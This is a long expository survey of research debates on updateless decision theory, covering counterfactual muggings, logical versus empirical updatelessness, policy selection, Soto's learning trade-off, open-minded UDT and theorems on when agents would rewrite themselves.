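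In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. The example raises the question of how many of the usual shortcuts for testing primes the agent should use before it decides. Demski gives no figures, but suppose the number has 100 digits and is not prime. Omega therefore asks for $100, and would have paid $10,000 if the number had been prime. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of a prime is above 1 in 101. About 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so an agent that knows only the size should refuse. If it then finds that the number is not divisible by 2 or 3, the probability rises to about 1 in 77, and it should pay. If a proper test then shows that the number is not prime, it should refuse again. An agent can therefore refuse because it knows too little or because it knows too much,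 and it is hard to see why the middle stage should count as the right one.

Richard Ngo later suggested using an earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how the agent should use the beliefs of day f(n). With the logarithm, the agent acting on day 1,000,000 would then start from the beliefs of about day 4. Martín Soto replied that extra levels do not remove the trade-off, which he went on to study in general. Demski thought it better to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless might give up control to entities we don't think exist, and one that updates too much might miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere in a multiverse.

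Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and immediately commit to ignoring the coin. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. Also, not all information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore, so the agent needs to decide how its action should depend on each piece of information. A policy specifies this dependence.

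Demski was also unsure how reflectively consistent the method is. A policy might call for replacing itself with another that runs equally fast, but it could instead consult the inductor about what the other policy would do, and do that. So some consistency result seemed likely. However, the policy is then locked in, and Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace its way of deciding.

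### All-upside and mixed-upside

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, which Demski called "just a small note", followed in February 2018. It separates two reasons an agent might gain from not updating.

Demski's example of an all-upside case, in which the agent itself gains, is Agent Simulates Predictor. An agent that decides from its earlier point of view gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, which is better whatever the prior. The mixed-upside example is counterfactual mugging, where the agent that has to decide only loses money and no longer believes in the versions of itself that gain. Whether paying has a higher expected value therefore depends entirely on the prior.

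Demski points out that a decision theory can handle only the all-upside cases, as an earlier proposal called asymptotic decision theory did. A natural theory that handles only the mixed-upside cases seems unlikely. Policy selection handles both kinds to a limited extent, but Demski thought it plausible that they need separate mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly, with strong guarantees, and another that offers a weaker guarantee for mixed-upside cases, where some mess and compromise seem unavoidable.

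One commenter objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both types. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that has worked out that the closed box is empty gets nothing by taking only that box. The commenter argued that doing so can make the agent's own situation impossible, because the predictor would have filled the box for an agent that takes one box even then. By contrast, the person who sees tails in a counterfactual mugging exists whatever they decide. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. A commitment in an all-upside case rules out some possible worlds and is definitely an improvement, while one in a mixed-upside case is a gamble. This definition is better than the original because it does not require the agent with the empty box to profit. It also explains why the distinction matters for logical uncertainty. If nobody knows what the right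 prior is, choices that are good under any prior are much easier to justify.

Demski answered the commenter who held that reflective consistency requires full updatelessness by saying that combining updatelessness with logical induction is difficult at best and may be impossible. Demski wanted all-upside updatelessness but thought the mixed-upside kind "falls apart" under logical uncertainty. He suggested that the right theory might be reflectively consistent without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases. Otherwise, researchers might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what they wanted from it. The reply questions whether any agent can meet the commenter's standard, but it does not refute the commenter's argument, since an agent that foresees a mugging still has a reason to rewrite itself.

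The commenter's model of a mugging with short, medium and long proofs makes part of this difficulty precise. The agent looks for short proofs of what each choice yields if the mathematical statement is true and if it is false, adds the two amounts, and picks the choice with the higher total. Paying yields −$100 and $10,000, a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only by yielding $0 and $10,000, which requires a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the statement is true. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses. Together, these would form a medium-length proof that the statement is false, and by assumption only a long proof can settle it. So the agent pays, although it is too weak to know that the statement is hard.

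Demski responded to the suggestion that a logical inductor could guess this by adding that an inductor unable to guess would be right to allow for the possibility that the predictor settles the question. The commenter then proposed that the agent spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then run it. This is close to policy selection, and Demski raised the same problem of how long the agent should spend choosing.

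Another commenter thought "messiness and compromise" was unfair to policy selection, because it follows naturally from Savage's theorem in decision theory. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain conditions behaves as if maximising expected value. An act is any function from things you don't control to things you care about, so a whole strategy counts as an act. Demski did not dispute this. The messy part is deciding how much to think before choosing the strategy.

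The same exchange turned to how Omega picks its facts. Suppose Omega asks for $1 and would have paid $100 if the second prime number, which is 3, had been 4. The commenter suggested that the agent should rely on its uncertainty about how Omega chose the question instead of pretending not to know the second prime. Demski objected that some muggings are just bad deals, and that you shouldn't give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world that was always incredibly unlikely. Demski later allowed that an agent might pay even when Omega's condition is an obvious contradiction, if it knew that Omega's procedure was equally likely to pick a true sentence, because paying would then be part of a policy that does well on average. If Omega searches only for complicated falsehoods, the agent should refuse even if it cannot tell that they are false. In mixed-upside cases, the agent therefore needs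 a sensible prior about Omega as well as about mathematics.

Demski still used the distinction when asked later about progress, but reported no "significant payoffs yet" from splitting the problem this way and solving one part. All-upside cases call for "updatelessness without uncertainty", in which the agent makes no trade-offs and only needs to recognise the better strategy. This seems natural for an agent that has not yet worked out its probabilities, but Demski did not know how to make it fit well with logical induction.

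### How the two distinctions cross

Demski's two examples also differ in Garrabrant's sense. The usual counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside and empirical, since it depends on a coin, while Agent Simulates Predictor is all-upside and logical, since it depends on the result of a computation. But mixed-upside cases can also be logical, as in the pi-digit mugging from Nesov's earlier *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, and all-upside cases can be empirical, as in an example Chris Leong supplied in December 2019.

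In Leong's Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which cousin_it discovered independently, Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 however it lands. As Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* restates the problem, Omega then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. On either result, you end up with $9,900 if you always pay and nothing if you never pay.

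In September 2020 Leong replaced the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega tells you the digit, asks for $100, and pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would also hand over the money if told the digit had the opposite parity. Omega only needs to work out how you would respond to a false input, so nobody has to imagine a world where pi is different. Leong called the result "all-upside" and credited the term to Demski.

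None of these authors set out the two distinctions together, but applying both definitions to their problems gives the following table.

| | All-upside | Mixed-upside |
|---|---|---|
| **Empirical** | Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma with a coin: always paying yields $9,900 either way | Counterfactual mugging with a coin: paying yields $10,000 or −$100 |
| **Logical** | Agent Simulates Predictor; Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma with a digit of pi | Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi |

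Leong's problems are all-upside only if you compare always paying with never paying. If you pay only on tails and the coin lands heads, you keep your $100 and still receive $10,000, which is better than the $9,900 you get by always paying. So a causal agent that has seen heads, and treats its response to tails as already fixed, will refuse to pay. One reply to Leong pointed out that an evidential agent can get the $9,900 without being updateless if it thinks its responses to heads and tails are correlated enough.

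Leong hoped the problem would show that considering only the outcome you have seen is a mistake, and so support paying in Nesov's ordinary mugging too. The same reply expressed doubt about this. Someone who pays in Leong's problem but refuses in Nesov's can explain the difference by looking only at the outcome they have seen, because even on that outcome always paying leaves them better off in Leong's problem, while it leaves them worse off in Nesov's.

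## Later work on whether logical updatelessness is possible or wanted

Policy selection only approximates logical updatelessness. By May 2018, some people who had wanted the full version doubted that anyone could achieve it. One of them, writing after a discussion with Demski, argued that there is often no good answer to what an agent would do if mathematics were different, and that an agent should learn a great deal before it chooses a policy.

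### What Omega has to alter

Suppose Omega's offer depends on a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays $2, but only to an agent that would have paid the $1 if the digit had been 0. The digit is in fact 1, and the agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor powerful enough to predict it.

Omega has to work out what this agent would do if the digit were 0. A commenter objected in 2009 that the answer depends on arbitrary details of Omega's own code, and an inductor makes the problem worse. Its traders calculate pi in every efficient way, including with encrypted algorithms, algorithms nobody has invented yet, and programs that return an error if someone changes their bits. To make them all output 0, Omega would also have to falsify the mathematics those calculations rely on, and so on until it had changed all of mathematics.

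Omega could instead alter only the calculations it recognises. Imagine two inductors, A and B, that both predict the real digit correctly. Most of A's wealth belongs to traders whose calculations Omega overlooks. In Omega's altered world, A remains confident that the digit is 1, so it expects to lose almost nothing by promising to pay if the digit is 0, and it pays. Most of B's wealth belongs to traders that Omega does alter, so B believes the digit is 0 and refuses. In the real world, A gets the $2 and B gets nothing. The writer called this an unfair problem because Omega rewards how the agent thinks instead of what it does.

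Two readers disagreed. One pointed out that the mugging is supposed to involve a digit the agent can't predict, and that an inductor can't predict a digit that is hard enough to compute. The other described a mugging in which Omega alters nothing. Nobody can yet tell whether a particular digit is odd or even, but everyone will be able to later. Omega now sets p to its estimate of the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent can choose whether to pay Omega $1. An agent that Omega can rely on to pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50.

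This second reply seems right. Omega sets p while it is still uncertain about the digit, so it needs only an ordinary conditional probability. The first mugging is unfair because Omega tampers, but an agent can have reason to disregard the result of a computation even when nobody tampers.

### Learning what the prediction holds fixed

The writer's other argument begins with two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. Omega bases a mugging on the second bit. If it is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. The agent may look at the first bit beforehand.

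If it always pays, it can expect 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks at the first bit and agrees to pay only when that bit is 1, it does better. When the first bit is 1, the mugging is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. When it is 0, the mugging is worth −$0.25, so the agent should refuse. The first bit is 1 half the time, so this policy is worth $0.625.

Looking helps only if Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it imagines a different second bit. If Omega also always imagines that the first bit is 0, an agent that pays only on a 1 never collects the $2 and sometimes loses $1. In that case, the agent should decide before looking that it will pay.

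The general result is a version of the standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Let x be the information that Omega holds fixed, f a policy for responding to everything else, and R(f) the reward. Then

Σ P(x) · max E(R(f) | x) ≥ max Σ P(x) · E(R(f) | x)

where each sum runs over the values of x and each maximum is over the policies f. An agent that picks the best policy for each x does at least as well as one that picks a single policy for all of them. In the example, the left side is $0.625 and the right side is $0.50. The proof uses ordinary probability theory, so it does not quite apply to logical inductors.

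*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a similar example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega shows you some practice tosses, then makes the toss that counts. On heads it asks for $10, and on tails it may give you $100. If Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses you could have seen, you should pay even when the tosses make heads look almost certain. Agreeing to pay after a particular run of tosses adds $50 times the probability of that run to your expected reward, and costs at most $10 times the same probability.

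These examples weaken Garrabrant's distinction as a guide to what an agent should ignore. A practice toss is an observation, and whether the agent should update on it depends on what Omega does with it. The same would hold for a computation. The examples do not affect Garrabrant's claim that logical updatelessness is harder to achieve.

### Agents that think about each other

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) connects UDT's trouble with logical uncertainty to its trouble with other agents. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive straight at each other. A driver who swerves alone loses, and if neither swerves they crash. A UDT agent does well against an opponent that updates, because it can adopt a policy of going straight and leave the opponent to swerve. But two UDT agents each want to settle their policy before the other does, which Demski calls "a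 race to make the most uninformed decision".

To coordinate, each agent needs some idea of what the other will do. Game theorists often explain how players arrive at compatible strategies by supposing that they learn from many real or imagined rounds of play. Learning from imagined rounds means updating on computations. An agent that chooses its policy before doing this thinking can rely only on its prior, and two agents have no particular reason to share one. Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about empirical facts and saw little sense in being updateless about logical ones, but he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently and suspected that no clean division exists.

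An exchange in the comments shows how updating on computations can also hurt an agent. One reader described an agent that, in Chicken, swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another asked what a person should do against such an agent if it had enough computing power to simulate them. The person should go straight, since the agent will work this out and swerve. The first reader conceded that a person who trusts the agent's proof system wins this way. The agent loses despite its greater computing power because it treats what it has proved about its opponent as settled.

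A commenter under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), a post about trading with parties you cannot contact, agrees with Demski that logical updates are needed. The commenter argues that updateless policies make good use of existing coordination, such as between one agent's possible selves, but cannot create it between agents that have never considered each other. Such agents could each agree to be guided by a shared computation, a sort of contract, before they know its output. Following the output would then be a logical update. The commenter only sketches this idea and admits that it may be hard to follow.

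### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless agents built from logical inductors, argued in 2024 that no agent can get both the full benefit of learning and the full benefit of ignoring what it learns. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help you in situations you can't foresee. But if your actions depend on the digit, you may no longer coordinate with the version of you that would have existed if the digit were different, and you would lose the benefit of that coordination.

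If you knew which situations were coming, you could avoid the conflict. If the digit will be useful only when a quiz host asks for it, you could commit to computing it for the host and then forgetting it. If ignorance will be useful only in one particular mugging, you could commit to paying in that mugging and learn the digit anyway. But you usually don't know either of these things in advance. Learning everything and deciding later which facts to use doesn't help either. If that decision depends on the facts, so do your actions, and other agents can take advantage of this. If it doesn't, you have chosen a policy from your prior.

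Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier work on decision theory had prompted Dai's, replied that updatelessness never means refusing to learn. An updateless agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so information can't harm it and it has no reason to avoid any. Another respondent similarly said that in Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent may already know what the predictor did, as long as it chooses its policy without using that knowledge and then applies the policy.

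Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn freely, and restated the trade-off as a choice about how far to let future actions depend on future information. The agent has to make this choice from its prior, and Soto accepted that it loses nothing by the standard of that prior. Problems arise only if the prior is bad, or if other agents' priors lead them to incompatible policies. Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the idea that updateless agents must stay ignorant, but it does not show that they are safe from a bad prior. A bad prior is a greater worry for logical facts, because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything.

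### Updating on computations only

One reader of Soto's argument proposed an agent that updates on computations but not on observations, the same division Garrabrant had made. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that seem common in practice. It would lose money in logical counterfactual muggings, but the reader thought these would be rare. If they weren't, the agent could find a way to bind itself, for instance by building another agent to face them.

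Soto had two objections. The first came from W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, which argues that no sharp line separates statements that are true because of what they mean from statements that depend on how the world is. If so, no sharp line separates computations from observations either. Soto was unsure whether this mattered in practice and was willing to assume that all the relevant agents would classify information the same way.

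The other objection was that some agents might still try to gain by ignoring logical information, and an agent that had stopped ignoring it could lose to them. Soto expected few literal muggings, but thought that bargaining would often have the same structure. Committing when the need arose would not be enough, because the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about the situation, and might choose badly.

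The reader answered that the line is perfectly clear, because given a prior over possible universes and a channel through which observations arrive, you can define an agent that is updateless with respect to the prior but updates on every calculation it performs internally. The reader also asked for a realistic bargaining case where logical updatelessness helps, since it seemed to lead to terrible decisions in Soto's examples. Soto was short of time and did not give one there.

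The reader's definition is clear enough to build an agent from, but it classifies information by how the agent gets it rather than by what it is about. Suppose Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th digit of pi is even. This is an observation, so the agent doesn't update on it and pays. If the agent computes the same digit itself, it updates and refuses to pay. An agent with a calculator could therefore choose whether to update by choosing whether to use the calculator or work out the digit in its head. So Quine's point has some practical importance, though it doesn't make the proposed agent impossible.

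A third participant argued that logical and empirical uncertainty differ in kind, because unlimited computing power would remove the first but not the second. This difference explains why the two are hard to treat alike, but it does not mean that an agent should always update on one and never on the other.

Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) gives a different reason for updating on logic. Any updateless agent can keep acting on a mistaken prior, and Wyeth argues that this danger is much worse when the agent is also updateless about logic, because one early error about mathematics could commit it to a stupid strategy forever. Wyeth prefers an evidential agent that uses everything it currently knows, including its mathematics, to choose a policy for the future. Such an agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before it concluded that it should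 rewrite itself, in which case it would commit itself with better beliefs. But Wyeth grants that it might also start rewriting itself as soon as it was created, when it knew almost nothing.

### Letting the prior change

Another remedy for a bad prior is to let the agent revise it. *Open-minded updatelessness* does this for agents that have overlooked a possibility entirely, rather than given it a low probability. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of that possibility. It then follows the best policy still available according to that prior, whereas a closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan.

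The post's example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first. Alice decides to go straight whatever she sees, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. The predictor goes straight instead, and Alice then considers for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and go straight no matter what. A closed-minded Alice still goes straight and crashes, while an open-minded Alice considers what probability she should have assigned to crazy predictors and swerves if it is high enough.

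A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight, which can make Alice think of crazy predictors and frighten her into swerving. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that in some games no policy is both immune to such exploitation and optimal under the revised prior, and it favors optimality over immunity. Alice would have accepted the same risk if she had thought of crazy predictors from the start.

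The post sets logical uncertainty aside, and the person who first described races to commit early asked in the comments whether this leaves the hardest part unaddressed. To reconstruct a prior, you have to remove your empirical evidence and keep your logical knowledge. The commenter doubted that you can separate the two cleanly, and thought that agents could still race to influence one another's thinking. One of the post's defenders gave an example of the difficulty. Suppose you first hear of a mathematical claim at the same moment as you see its proof, and then face a counterfactual mugging based on it. You would have to act on the probability you should have given the claim earlier, but nobody knows how to assign one. The defender replied that every theory that relies on logical priors has this problem.

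*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) tests the updateless position by having Omega repeat Nesov's counterfactual mugging every week, always based on the same coin toss. If paying once is a good deal by your prior, so is paying every week forever, and a UDT agent never stops. Demski expected readers to feel more foolish about paying as the weeks went by, and even more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

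Demski also imagines a world of lizards who, like No-mega, reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings. If the prior gives that world enough weight, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay even after learning that it isn't in the lizard world. An agent that has to learn about its world needs a broad prior, which will include many such odd worlds.

Demski's suggested remedy, Eventual Learning, has the agent at time t use UDT with the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), where f keeps growing. The agent is updateless about recent information but eventually updates on everything. This resembles policy selection, extended to observations, and has the same problem of choosing f. It also treats the coin and the digit of pi alike, since the agent stops paying in both endless muggings. One commenter preferred to treat them differently, relying on a prior for physics and learning from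 experience about logic, but had not yet proved that this leads to Eventual Learning.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also considers letting the possible worlds bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come five times. If the bargain maximises the product of your final wealth on heads and on tails, you should pay twice. This leaves you with $300 in one world and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives 6,100,000, and paying all five times gives zero. Demski offers this as a toy analysis. He notes that in a single mugging the world that pays gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to bargain unless the mugging is part of a larger deal.

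An imagined critic in the post objects that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, and that UDT departs from the best response to its situation only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that a reason found in the prior may not be a good one. If you had to give an AI the human prior and had narrowed it down to two candidates, you would want the AI to find out which was right and update on the answer. People are likewise still working out what their own priors are.

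### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

The critic also objects that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself. In 2024 Demski could answer that nobody had published a proof that UDT agents don't want to. Demski and colleagues gave one the following year. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the two are equally good. An agent using UDT1.1, which evaluates whole policies, therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

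Demski had suggested that an agent with a foolish prior might rewrite itself because of its ignorance. The theorem rules this out in a fair world, however foolish the prior, provided the agent can calculate the expected utility of every policy. Real agents can't calculate this. Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later self.

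Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and needs stronger assumptions. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, though it knows which choice it is making. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will press red, and would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The second theorem assumes that such cases do not arise. A third theorem allows the agent to know how it will decide without knowing what it will decide, but each rewrite may change only one response. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

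None of the three theorems covers logical uncertainty. Demski's earlier work with Soto had produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good, and the work produced no such theorem. One obstacle is that an agent that learns by thinking has no fixed list of possible observations, so its policy has to respond to its entire belief state. Each day an inductor assigns prices to finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any sentence it has priced, so the inductor has no probability for the belief state its policy must respond to.

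Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction adds rules for beliefs about these very long sentences, so that each change in the inductor's prices counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further conditions, would make it possible to prove a theorem for UDT 1.0 under logical uncertainty. The theorem would still have to assume some form of fairness, so it would not apply to the 2018 example in which Omega pays inductor A but not inductor B because of how their traders calculate pi.
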